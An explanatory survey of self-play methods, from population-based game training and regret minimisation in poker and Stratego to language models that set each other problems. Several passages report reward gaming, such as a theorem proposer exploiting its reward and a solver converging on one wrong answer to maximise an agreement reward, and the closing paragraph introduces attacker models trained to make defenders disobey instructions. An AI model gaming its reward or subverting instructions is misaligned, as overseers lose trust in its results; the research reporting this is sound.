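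*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares PSRO variants on larger games with equal training budgets. It measures population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the best mix a population can form. The table shows averages over four runs of 13-card Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bidding (lower is better).

| How PSRO chooses opponents | After 19 million steps | After 154 million steps |
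|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Equilibrium mix of past players | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Least exploitable mix of past players | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Several mixes, keeping the most useful response | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Unlike the second rule, the third accounts for opponents outside the population. In round 2 of the rock-paper-scissors example, the equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, which loses 1 to scissors. The least exploitable mix is two thirds paper and one third rock, which loses only 1/3.

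By the end, the first three rules were too close to rank with confidence. Zhang and colleagues' own method clearly did best. It trains responses to several different mixes, estimates how exploitable the population would be with each response added, and keeps the response that makes the population least exploitable. It also keeps the attacker it trained to make that estimate. In Kuhn poker, a very small game, the method had no advantage over the equilibrium rule.

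### How large the population must be

Double oracle had to find every strategy in rock-paper-scissors because the equilibrium uses all three. The same can happen in a larger game even when its equilibrium is simple. Zhang and colleagues consider any rule that chooses opponents using only the results between current members of the population. They prove that for every such rule and every number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium of the whole game or has to add every strategy first.

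Even when the equilibrium is a single strategy, PSRO might need 99 rounds in a game with 100 strategies, where a rule with access to the whole payoff table would need at most three. Such games are built to be difficult for PSRO, and Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that equilibria in many games use relatively few strategies. But nobody knows in advance how many strategies a game like StarCraft requires.

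### The cost of approximate best responses

Each new player in PSRO requires a full reinforcement learning run, and a player trained from scratch has to relearn the basics of the game. Lanctot and colleagues reduced the waiting time by training a fixed number of players in parallel, each against slightly outdated copies of the others. Each of AlphaStar's twelve learners used 32 specialised chips for 44 days and ran 16,000 games at once. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to follow AlphaStar's design with five learners, which could generate games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed.

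Approximation also makes it hard to know when to stop. An exact best response that gains nothing proves that the population has reached an equilibrium, but a learned one may just be weak. Hernandez and colleagues added a new player only if its win rate over recent matches passed a threshold, and small changes to this test had large effects. Requiring 60% over 30 matches produced a population of 332 players and took more than two days, most of it spent solving the payoff table. When the threshold was 85%, the run ended in four minutes without adding any players, because the random starting player was already close to equilibrium and hard to beat that often.

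### Strategies that no member has found

A population can look as if it has a clear ranking because a strategy is missing. In a population of rock and paper, paper always beats rock, and only adding scissors would reveal the cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that any player that seems inferior may belong to a cycle that the population has only partly discovered. No calculation on the existing payoff table can rule this out, so finding the missing strategy depends on how well new learners explore.

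Learning agents explore StarCraft poorly on their own. A player that has mastered ground units gets worse when it first tries aircraft, and random changes are very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions needed to use aircraft well. AlphaStar relied on human games to supply the missing variety. Its learners started from a network trained to imitate human players, and training penalized them for straying from that network and rewarded them for following strategies sampled from human games. In short experiments, main agents that used human data in all three ways reached a rating of 1,540, against 149 with no human data. That gap is several times larger than the gain from adding exploiters, so much of the league's variety probably came from people.

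Strategies that neither people nor exploiter agents had tried could still beat AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaStar's games against the public, played under anonymous accounts, do not directly measure how well opponents could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

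## Self-play under hidden information in poker, Stratego and Generals.io

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five kept older versions of themselves to train against. More recent programs have beaten the best human players at Stratego and Generals.io, two games with much hidden information, while training only against their newest version. They use regularisation to prevent the cycling that hidden information would otherwise cause.

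### Why bluffing causes cycles

In a tiny poker game, Ann and Ben each put $1 in the pot. Ann draws an ace or a queen with equal probability, and Ben always holds a king. Ann can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet another $1. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose his $1, or call by adding $1. Ann loses nothing by betting every ace, so her only real decision is whether to bluff with a queen. The table gives her average winnings per hand.

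| | Ben always calls | Ben always folds |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann never bluffs** | $0.50 | $0 |
| **Ann always bluffs** | $0 | $1.00 |

If Ben always calls, Ann should stop bluffing. Once she stops, Ben should fold to every bet. Ann should then bluff every time, so Ben should call again. Two learners that respond only to each other's latest strategy will repeat this cycle forever. At equilibrium, Ann bluffs with a third of her queens, Ben calls two thirds of her bets, and Ann wins 33 cents per hand on average.

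Whether Ben should call depends on how often Ann would have bet with a queen, even in a hand where she holds the ace. Ann's bluffs also affect how much she earns with an ace, which averages $1.67 when Ben calls two thirds of the time but only $1 if she never bluffs and Ben has learned to fold. A chess position has a fixed value that a program can search for by playing forward, but the value of a bet in poker also depends on what both players would do with cards they don't hold.

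Some games with hidden information have a good strategy that uses no randomness. In Dark Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's stones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) gives a fixed plan with which the first player always wins on a 3×3 board. But *Student of Games* (2021) notes that, in general, standard reinforcement learning in self-play does not guarantee that more training will reduce exploitability.

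### Counterfactual regret minimisation in poker

In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues published counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which became the standard way to solve poker games. It tracks regret separately at every decision point, meaning everything a player can see when choosing a move. For a decision point I and a move a, each round of the algorithm computes

```
v(I, a) = sum over hidden situations h of
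          P(chance and the opponent lead to h) × (average payoff of a in h)

regret(I, a) ← regret(I, a) + v(I, a) − v(I)

next probability of a = max(regret(I, a), 0)
                        / (sum over moves b of max(regret(I, b), 0))
```

where v(I) is the average of v(I, a) under the player's current strategy. If no move has positive regret, the player chooses evenly. The method is "counterfactual" because P leaves out the player's own earlier moves, as if the player had been trying to reach I.

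Suppose Ann always bets an ace, and she and Ben otherwise start by choosing each option half the time. With a queen, bluffing then earns Ann −$0.50 on average and checking earns −$1. She draws a queen half the time, so v is −0.25 for bluffing and −0.5 for checking, and her regrets are 0.125 and −0.125. In round 2 she always bluffs as a result. Ben's regret is higher for calling, so he always calls, and every bluff costs Ann $2. Her total regrets become 0.125 for bluffing and 0.375 for checking, so in round 3 she bluffs a quarter of the time.

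These strategies keep oscillating, but their averages converge to equilibrium. A player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at all the decision points, and each of those grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round goes to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the average strategies then also goes to zero, for the reason given earlier, but the latest strategy has no such guarantee.

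A variant called CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after every round, so a move that did badly early can return quickly. Rudolph and colleagues ran these methods for 512 rounds on small board games in which players cannot see each other's pieces. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. The table shows the exploitability of the resulting strategies.

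| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0016 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0012 |

CFR+ is best known for its result in two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) calls the game "essentially weakly solved". The calculation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days and produced a strategy called Cepheus, with an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is a forced opening bet. If it were $10, a perfect opponent would win about one cent per hand on average against Cepheus.

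CFR stores a table of numbers for every move at every decision point. For limit hold'em, this table took up 262 tebibytes before compression, and the tables for larger games are too big to store. Neural networks can replace the table, but according to Rudolph and colleagues, the most direct way to do this gives the networks very noisy feedback, especially in long games.

### Magnetic mirror descent

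Instead of averaging, a learner can use a rule under which its latest strategy converges. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning…*, proposed one called magnetic mirror descent. At each decision point, the new strategy is the π that maximises

```
  (average of q(a) over moves a drawn from π)
− α·KL(π, ρ)
− (1/η)·KL(π, current strategy)
```

KL(π, ρ) is the sum over moves of π(a)·log(π(a)/ρ(a)). It measures how far π is from ρ and is zero only when they are equal. The terms have different jobs:

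- **Payoff:** q(a) is the expected payoff of move a given how both players currently play. This term alone would produce a best response, which leads to cycling.
- **Magnet:** The second term is the regularisation. It pulls the strategy towards a reference ρ, usually an even mix of the available moves, with strength α.
- **Update size:** The third term discourages large changes in a single step. A larger η allows larger steps.

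The maximum has a simple formula, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

```
new π(a) ∝ [current π(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(η·q(a))]^(1/(1 + αη))
```

Against a fixed opponent, η controls how fast the strategy changes and α controls where it ends up. In the earlier example, Ann holds a queen, and bluffing is worth −0.5 and checking −1. If she starts from an even mix, one update with α = 0.1 and η = 1 raises her probability of bluffing from 50% to 61%. With η = 0.1, it rises only to 51%. If Ben never changed his strategy, repeated updates would bring Ann's probability of bluffing to 99% for either value of η. With α = 1, they would bring it to 62%.

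When both players learn, the two settings have to match. Sokota and colleagues prove convergence for step sizes up to

```
η ≤ α / L²
```

where L measures how strongly changes in the strategies affect the payoffs. As in the disc game, a weaker pull requires smaller steps. At the largest step size this allows, the guaranteed distance to the solution shrinks by a factor of 1 + α²/L² per step. For L = 1, it halves every 70 steps when α is 0.1, but only every 6,900 steps when α is 0.01.

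The proof covers games with one simultaneous move, and longer games if the learner represents its strategy in a special form. Neural-network versions update each decision point separately. The proof doesn't cover this, although separate updates also converged in the paper's experiments on small games.

The solution also differs from a Nash equilibrium. With an even magnet, it is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better moves but sometimes choose worse ones. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that exploitability therefore stays above zero while the magnet and α are fixed, and reports no known convergence proof for versions that gradually weaken the pull or move the magnet. In tests on four small games, Sokota and colleagues found that both versions roughly matched or beat CFR, though CFR+ did best.

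### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players see where the enemy pieces are but learn a piece's rank only when it fights. Each player can arrange their pieces in more than 10^33 ways, whereas a hold'em player can be dealt only 1,326 different pairs of cards. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program.

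DeepNash uses the moving reference described earlier instead of weakening the pull. It trains by self-play until the strategies roughly settle, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. It creates the pull by changing the rewards. When a player chooses a move a with probability π(a), and the reference strategy would choose it with probability ρ(a), DeepNash subtracts α·log(π(a)/ρ(a)) from the player's reward and adds it to the opponent's, so the game stays zero-sum.

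Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. With α = 0.2 and a reference strategy that chooses heads 99.9% of the time, the first round of training ends with the players choosing heads 90% and 26% of the time. Solving the same equations again with that result as the new reference gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives about 48% and 50%.

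The proof that these rounds lead to an equilibrium assumes that each round converges exactly, but a neural network playing Stratego can only approximate this. The network also gives every legal move, even a blunder, some probability, so DeepMind added steps that remove very unlikely moves.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego games on the Gravon website in April 2022, which put it third in the site's rankings. It also won over 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs. Perolat and colleagues did not measure its exploitability, because that requires finding a best response, which is computationally intractable in Stratego.

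*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Gravon result overstated DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had already left the site, whose final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

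### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues based their Stratego program, Ataraxos, on magnetic mirror descent. Training starts with large updates and a strong pull toward random play, then reduces both. The strong pull allows fast early learning without cycling, but keeping it strong would leave the final strategy too close to random. The step-size condition suggests that weakening the pull without also shrinking the updates would risk cycling.

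For the network that chooses moves, the reference picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. The strength of the pull is 0.05/n^0.3 after n training iterations. The learning rate, one of four controls on the size of the updates, is 0.5/n^1.1, kept between 0.000005 and 0.0001.

| Training iteration | Strength of the pull | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0001 |
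| 10,000 | 0.0032 | 0.00002 |
| 40,000 | 0.0021 | 0.000005 |

The program stayed weak when the researchers reduced the pull too slowly. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then lost most of its randomness. After that it could learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

Ataraxos also searches during play. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves deep. It then applies one more regularised update to its strategy for the current move. Searching raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the term that keeps the searched strategy close to the trained one, the rating fell to 1,733, far below its rating without search. The researchers attribute this to the search overfitting to quirks of Ataraxos's own play that other opponents did not share.

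Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and try to exploit it again in later games. He earned $100 for every win and $50 for every draw. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 World Championship.

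The training cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

In cross-play among 22 checkpoints from the same training run, with at least 2,000 games per pair, later checkpoints generally beat earlier ones. This suggests steady progress, at least against opponents from that run.

In Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, the results were closer. Without search, the program beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. He then played 50 games against the version with search, which used the opening arrangements he had just spent 50 games studying. The version with search won 31, lost 14 and drew 5.

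### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players move armies across a grid and try to capture the opponent's general. Each player sees only their own cells and those next to them, and both move simultaneously every half second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) asked whether self-play against only the current version of the agent would be enough in such a game.

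The Generals.io agent trained without a league or human games, and its only reward was for winning or losing. It used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update changes the probability of a move. An entropy bonus rewarded randomness, which has much the same effect as a magnet that pulls the agent toward choosing all moves equally often. Because an untrained agent moving at random almost never finds a distant general, training started with the two generals close together and gradually moved them apart.

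After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent played on the game's public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against one of the two highest-rated human players, and won 32 and lost 18 against the other. These two head-to-head records cover slightly more than the two months.

The version on the ladder was not the latest checkpoint but a running average of the network's weights:

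```
average ← 0.999·average + 0.001·latest weights
```

The average covers roughly the last thousand training iterations. Straka and colleagues compared it with the latest weights in three large training runs, playing 500 games at every thousandth iteration. From iteration 4,000 onwards, the average was stronger at every checkpoint they tested. Its mean lead was 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games, and its lead at the end was 32 points, or about 55% of games.

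Averaging network weights differs from the averaging in fictitious play or CFR, whose guarantees apply to mixing strategies. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging weights smooths out abrupt changes and preserves responses to opponents that the newest version no longer meets, but they leave the explanation open. Sokota and colleagues also used averaged weights for Ataraxos. When they compared the two, the average was about as strong as the latest weights or stronger, and it varied less between training runs.

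The two projects disagree somewhat about tuning. Sokota and colleagues found their schedules for weakening the pull and the updates crucial. Straka and colleagues tried three pairs of schedules and got similar strength from each, though they trained only one run per pair. They therefore suspect that the range of values matters more than the shape of the curve.

### Whether populations are necessary

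Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent show that a program can beat top players at large games with hidden information without training against a population. A population might still have helped, since neither project's ablations include a version trained against past opponents. The Generals.io agent beat an older, population-trained agent by 22 games to 1, but the two also differed in network design, rewards and use of human data.

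Rudolph and colleagues made a more direct comparison and argue that researchers gave up on ordinary reinforcement learning too early. PPO has rough equivalents of all three terms in magnetic mirror descent, since it also seeks a high payoff, can reward randomness and limits each update. They hypothesize that well-tuned methods of this type do at least as well as neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR.

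To test it, they wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of decision points each. These were phantom tic-tac-toe, 3×3 Dark Hex, the abrupt versions of both, and a form of Liar's Dice. The experiment had two stages:

1. For each of seven algorithms and five games, they tried 50 settings, with three runs of 10 million steps per setting.
2. They then trained the five best settings for each combination again, with ten new runs per setting.

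Across these 7,000 runs, PPO, a variant of it and magnetic mirror descent had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal. Neural fictitious play and DeepNash's algorithm matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. The neural version of CFR was never competitive.

PSRO, the neural form of double oracle, mostly did badly. In the four board games, the median exploitability across its settings was at least 0.98, where 1 means losing every game to a best response. Training each new player for longer did not help.

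Performance depended heavily on the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in play. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. This may explain why PPO looked poor in earlier comparisons, including the one by Sokota and colleagues, who tuned magnetic mirror descent but left PPO at its default settings. The results therefore support self-play with strong regularisation rather than self-play in its simplest form.

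These results are weaker evidence against populations in general. Rudolph and colleagues stress that they have not proved their hypothesis, that four of their five games are similar, and that they tested only the original PSRO out of dozens of variants. Ten million steps is also a small budget for a method that trains a new player in every round. In Zhang and colleagues' Goofspiel experiment, every version of PSRO was still improving well beyond that point.

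Populations may also matter more in some games than in others. AlphaStar's agents forgot how to beat some older versions when they trained only against the current one, but Ataraxos's checkpoints showed no comparable forgetting. Regularisation is only one possible reason for this difference, because the two programs differ in many other ways.

### Beating people and being hard to exploit

Players with low exploitability usually beat people, but some highly exploitable players do too. The poker program Polaris narrowly defeated a team of professionals at limit hold'em in 2008. Researchers later calculated that a best response to Polaris would win roughly a quarter of a bet per game, hundreds of times as much as a best response to Cepheus would. KataGo was also far stronger than any human when the ring attack beat it.

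Even the best methods in the exploitability comparison were some way from equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues estimated the exploitability of magnetic mirror descent with trained attackers, as a check on their software. After 10 million steps, the attackers won an average of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. Stratego is vastly larger than these 3×3 games. Ataraxos trained for much longer, but its results against people don't show how far it is from equilibrium.

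Niemeijer's match was a better test than most, because he knew that the program's strategy was fixed, and he had time and a financial incentive. But 20 games is not many for finding a flaw in a strategy that randomises. If Ann bluffed with 40% of her queens instead of a third, Ben would need to see what she did with about 200 queens to be reasonably sure of the difference. The strongest Generals.io player had 256 games, and the attackers in Go had far more.

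An attacker might exploit Ataraxos's guesses about hidden pieces. The network that makes them learned only from self-play games, so an opponent with very different habits could mislead it. Sokota and colleagues trained it with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, to help it handle unfamiliar positions. They do not report how it performs against an opponent that deliberately tries to confuse it.

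Of the large systems here, only the limit hold'em programs Cepheus and Polaris have had their exploitability measured, using calculations that cover every possible opponent. The papers on DeepNash, Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent report matches against people and other programs, but none reports training an attacker against a frozen copy of its system. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, but the code for Ataraxos and the training code for the Generals.io agent are public, so other researchers could train attackers against those two. The first ring attack on KataGo took about 10% of the compute used to train KataGo, and 10% of Ataraxos's training compute would cost less than $1,000.

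## Language models that set each other problems

Self-play needs an opponent and a way to decide who won, and a mathematics problem comes with neither. Researchers who want to train language models by self-play therefore often have one copy of a model, the proposer, write problems for another copy, the solver. A typical round goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems, and a filter discards unusable ones.
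2. The solver attempts each remaining problem several times.
3. A checker marks the answers. The solver earns a reward for each correct one, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both roles.

A single model can play both roles using different prompts, or two models that start out identical can take one role each and train in turns. Some researchers also use "self-play" for methods that train a model to match a fixed set of expert answers. These methods are a form of imitation, as Li, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026).

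### Rewarding problems of middling difficulty

A proposer that earned its reward from the solver's failures alone would learn to write impossible problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid this by paying nothing for a problem that no attempt solves. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, then

```
proposer's reward = 0        if p = 0 or p = 1
                  = 1 − p    otherwise
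```

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *R-Zero*, have no correct answer to compare with, so they use agreement instead. If m is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the reward, which *Learning What to Practice* (2026) also adopts, is

```
proposer's reward = 1 − 2·|m − 1/2|
```

Here are both rewards for six problems that the solver attempts eight times each.

| The solver's eight answers | p | Absolute Zero's reward | m | R-Zero's reward |
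|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Six correct, two different errors | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Four correct, four different errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One correct, seven different errors | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| One correct, four with the same error, three other errors | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All with the same error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Absolute Zero rewards the problem-setter most for the hardest problem that the solver ever gets right, while R-Zero rewards it most when half the solver's attempts agree on an answer. Both roles score badly on an impossible problem, so neither game is zero-sum, and the convergence guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't apply.

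A solver doesn't necessarily learn anything from a problem of middling difficulty. A yes-or-no question that it can only guess at would earn a good reward under either formula. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes small interactive games as Python programs, each with a hint. Part of the proposer's reward is the solver's average score with the hint minus its average without it. In one game the averages were 0.65 and 0.30, a gap of 0.35. The gap is close to zero both for games the solver has mastered and for games it can't win even with help. The rest of the reward, with a weight of 60%, favours games that the solver wins 40–60% of the time.

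### What decides whether an answer is right

Chen, Wang and Qu (July 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and ranked the possible checkers by reliability. Proof checkers come first, followed by running code, then trained judges, and finally the model's own confidence or agreement with itself. They observe that systems with more reliable checkers have improved themselves more, but call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

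A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so an invalid proof gets no reward, but the checker can't assess whether the theorem was worth proving. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem-proving system by Luke Bailey and colleagues in which the proposer learned to exploit its reward. Bailey's team responded by adding a third role that scores each proposed theorem for relevance.

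Absolute Zero relies on running code. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python computes the output. The solver then sees two of these three items and has to work out the third:

- **Output:** predict what the program returns.
- **Input:** find any input that produces the given output.
- **Program:** write a program from example inputs and outputs, which must also work on examples the solver hasn't seen.

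Before a problem enters training, Python runs its program twice to check that it finishes without errors and gives the same output both times. Zhao and colleagues started with a single program, which returned its input unchanged.

*SPIRAL* (2025) has two copies of a model play zero-sum text games, with no proposer. The rules reliably determine who won, but a win doesn't directly show that the winner's reasoning was sound.

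R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct and trains the solver to give it, with no outside checker. In the fifth row of the table, this would train the solver to repeat its own mistake.

### Gains on outside benchmarks

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, compare these methods on two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). R-Diverse is their modification of R-Zero. The overall score is the average of four scores, one for mathematics, which is itself an average over seven benchmarks, and one for each of three tests of general reasoning.

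| Method | Source of the verdict | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 27.1 | 34.5 |
| Absolute Zero | Running code | 33.6 | 39.0 |
| SPIRAL | Rules of a game | 34.2 | – |
| R-Zero, three rounds | Majority vote | 34.6 | 38.7 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | Majority vote | 36.7 | 40.8 |

Majority voting did about as well as running code, which is surprising given its place at the bottom of the ranking. But the methods also train on different problems, R-Zero on mathematics and Absolute Zero on programs. Short runs may also mostly bring out abilities that the model already had. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how far this explanation goes.

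Larger models gained more in Absolute Zero's own tests. The average coding and mathematics score rose from 35.0 to 40.7 for a 3B model, from 40.2 to 50.4 for a 7B model and from 40.1 to 53.3 for a 14B model. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps while the others kept improving. Some of the benchmarks are small. On one competition with 30 problems, the 7B model's score rose from 6.7% to 20%, or from two problems to six.

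Liu and colleagues trained for 400 steps and tested on eight other benchmarks. SPADE raised the average score from 38.9 to 44.1 for the 4B model, from 49.8 to 55.5 for the 8B model and from 50.2 to 58.3 for the 30B model. Training on a fixed set of hand-built environments raised the 30B model's average to only 53.0. With SPADE, the 30B model gained the most, up to 18 points, on logic and mathematics puzzles that resemble the training games, and improved by about one point on competition mathematics.

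### Three failures that look alike

The solver's success rate during training can't show whether the solver is improving, just as a win rate against the latest opponent can't show whether a player is. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver's accuracy dropped sharply each time the proposer introduced new, harder questions. Outside benchmarks show when progress stops but not why, because at least three failures can produce the same plateau or decline.

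| Failure | What goes wrong | How to detect it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling among task types | Old types of problem keep coming back | Compare problems across rounds | Remembering and replaying old problems |
| Collapse onto a few tasks | One type of problem crowds out the others | Compare problems within a round | New material from outside |
| Drift of the answer key | The marking becomes less accurate | Re-mark a sample with a trusted checker | A better checker |

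A better checker fixes only drift in the answer key. Self-play can still cycle or collapse when every problem is valid and every answer is graded correctly.

### Repetition across rounds

To encourage variety, R-Zero groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in it. In a batch of 100, ten near-copies of one question lose 0.1 each. But a proposer that reuses 100 different questions from the previous round loses only 0.01 on each, because the penalty compares questions only within a batch. The penalty also doesn't catch questions that differ only in wording, such as a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and the same puzzle about cars and their wheels.

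Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question R-Zero generated was equivalent to one of its closest matches from earlier rounds. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% over training, even as the penalty for repetition fell. The 4B model's mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The 8B model's mathematics score fell much less, from 54.7 to 53.1, and its overall score was higher after five rounds (39.2) than the 38.7 reported for three.

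R-Diverse makes three changes:

- **Memory:** the proposer loses reward for questions that resemble any single past question, or past questions on average.
- **Comparison by method:** another model turns each question into a short program that solves it, and the similarity measure compares the programs instead of the wording.
- **Replay:** 30% of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds.

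With these changes, the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the 4B model's mathematics score rose in every round, to 52.6. The score was 49.6 without the memory component (which includes replay), 50.5 without the comparison by method, and 51.2 when only replay was removed.

Li and colleagues also ran a form of cross-play by testing each round's solver on 200 questions from each of the five rounds, scored against answers from GPT-4o. The final solver did better than the first-round solver on all five sets. It answered 60.5% of the first round's questions correctly, up from 55.0%, and 50.5% of the fifth round's, up from 41.0%. With 200 questions per set, each difference is uncertain by several points, but the consistent improvement is evidence against forgetting.

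These results don't establish that R-Zero was cycling in the strict sense, because a question that matches an earlier one may belong to a type that disappeared and came back, or to one the proposer never stopped using. R-Zero's questions also became more alike within each round, which points to collapse as well. Wrong answers from majority voting are probably not the main reason for R-Zero's decline over five rounds, because R-Diverse kept majority voting and still improved.

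### Collapse onto one task

SPADE shows a clearer case of collapse. Its proposer normally bases each game on a document from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science texts. When Liu and colleagues removed the documents, the proposer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. By their measure of variety, 100 games were equivalent to about 68 distinct games with the documents and 4 without. Checking that the code runs would not have prevented this, because a repeated maze can still run.

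Without the documents, the 30B model's average score peaked at 53.5, compared with 58.3 for the full system. With the documents but without SPADE's memory of past games, it peaked at 53.2. Both of these weaker runs peaked around step 111 and then declined. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its scores on the same benchmarks, so they understate how far the weaker runs later fell.

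### Drift of the answer key

R-Zero trains its solver on answers chosen by majority vote, and these answers became less reliable as the questions got harder. VentureBeat reports that the share of correct answers, judged against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third.

Pu and colleagues tested how much a checker matters and where it is needed. They trained a 4B model both to write Python programs, as proposer, and to predict their outputs, as solver. They rewarded the solver either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts. Under the agreement reward, an answer shared by 12 of 16 attempts earned 12/16. Separately, they trained with and without a filter that admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole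 number. The table shows accuracy on test problems, with ranges where they also varied the proposer's reward.

| Solver's reward | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Tiny language, filter on | Tiny language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 14% | 53% | 53% |
| True output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | 67% | 0.2–0.7% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, the agreement reward led the solver to give the same wrong answer on every attempt. Because this earns the maximum reward, training does not correct it. In Python, even the true-output reward failed without the filter. The proposer wrote programs whose output changed from run to run or depended on how Python displays numbers, so the "true" answers were partly noise. The true-output reward did not collapse in the tiny language, which rules out ambiguous programs.

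With a strict filter, the solver in this study learned under every reward, even when the reward was only agreement among its own answers. Chen and colleagues' survey cites the study as showing that self-play collapses if either the filter or the link between reward and reality fails, but the filter mattered more. This doesn't show that majority voting is safe by itself, because the filter used Python, an outside checker, to vet the problems before the solver voted on the answers. Ordinary mathematics questions, like those in R-Zero, have no equally simple test for whether they are well posed.

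Small errors in the filter did damage that test accuracy did not show. When the filter admitted 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy stayed at about 67%. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of them, but only 0.4% when it admitted 40%. Even then, an average over a wider mix of tasks remained slightly above its starting level. Comparing the reward with true answers during training would therefore have given a much earlier warning than the benchmark scores.

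Reliable marking doesn't guarantee lasting progress either. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Jianzhe Lin in which a model's coding success rose and then collapsed within a single run, even though the reward was verifiable. In Pu and colleagues' best run, which used both the filter and the true-output reward, accuracy rose quickly for 160 steps, more slowly until step 440, and then levelled off. With the strict filter and the agreement reward, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems still qualified for training late in the run. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of new problems at the right difficulty, and suggest adding problems from outside. Loosening the filter didn't help, even when they waited until step 150 to do it.

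## Training an attacker and a defender together

A proposer and a solver are only partly opponents, but developers also use a more adversarial form of self-play, in which an attacker learns to make defender models disobey their instructions while the defenders learn to resist. The largest published run of this kind produced GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI used in 2026 to make its GPT-5.6 models more robust.

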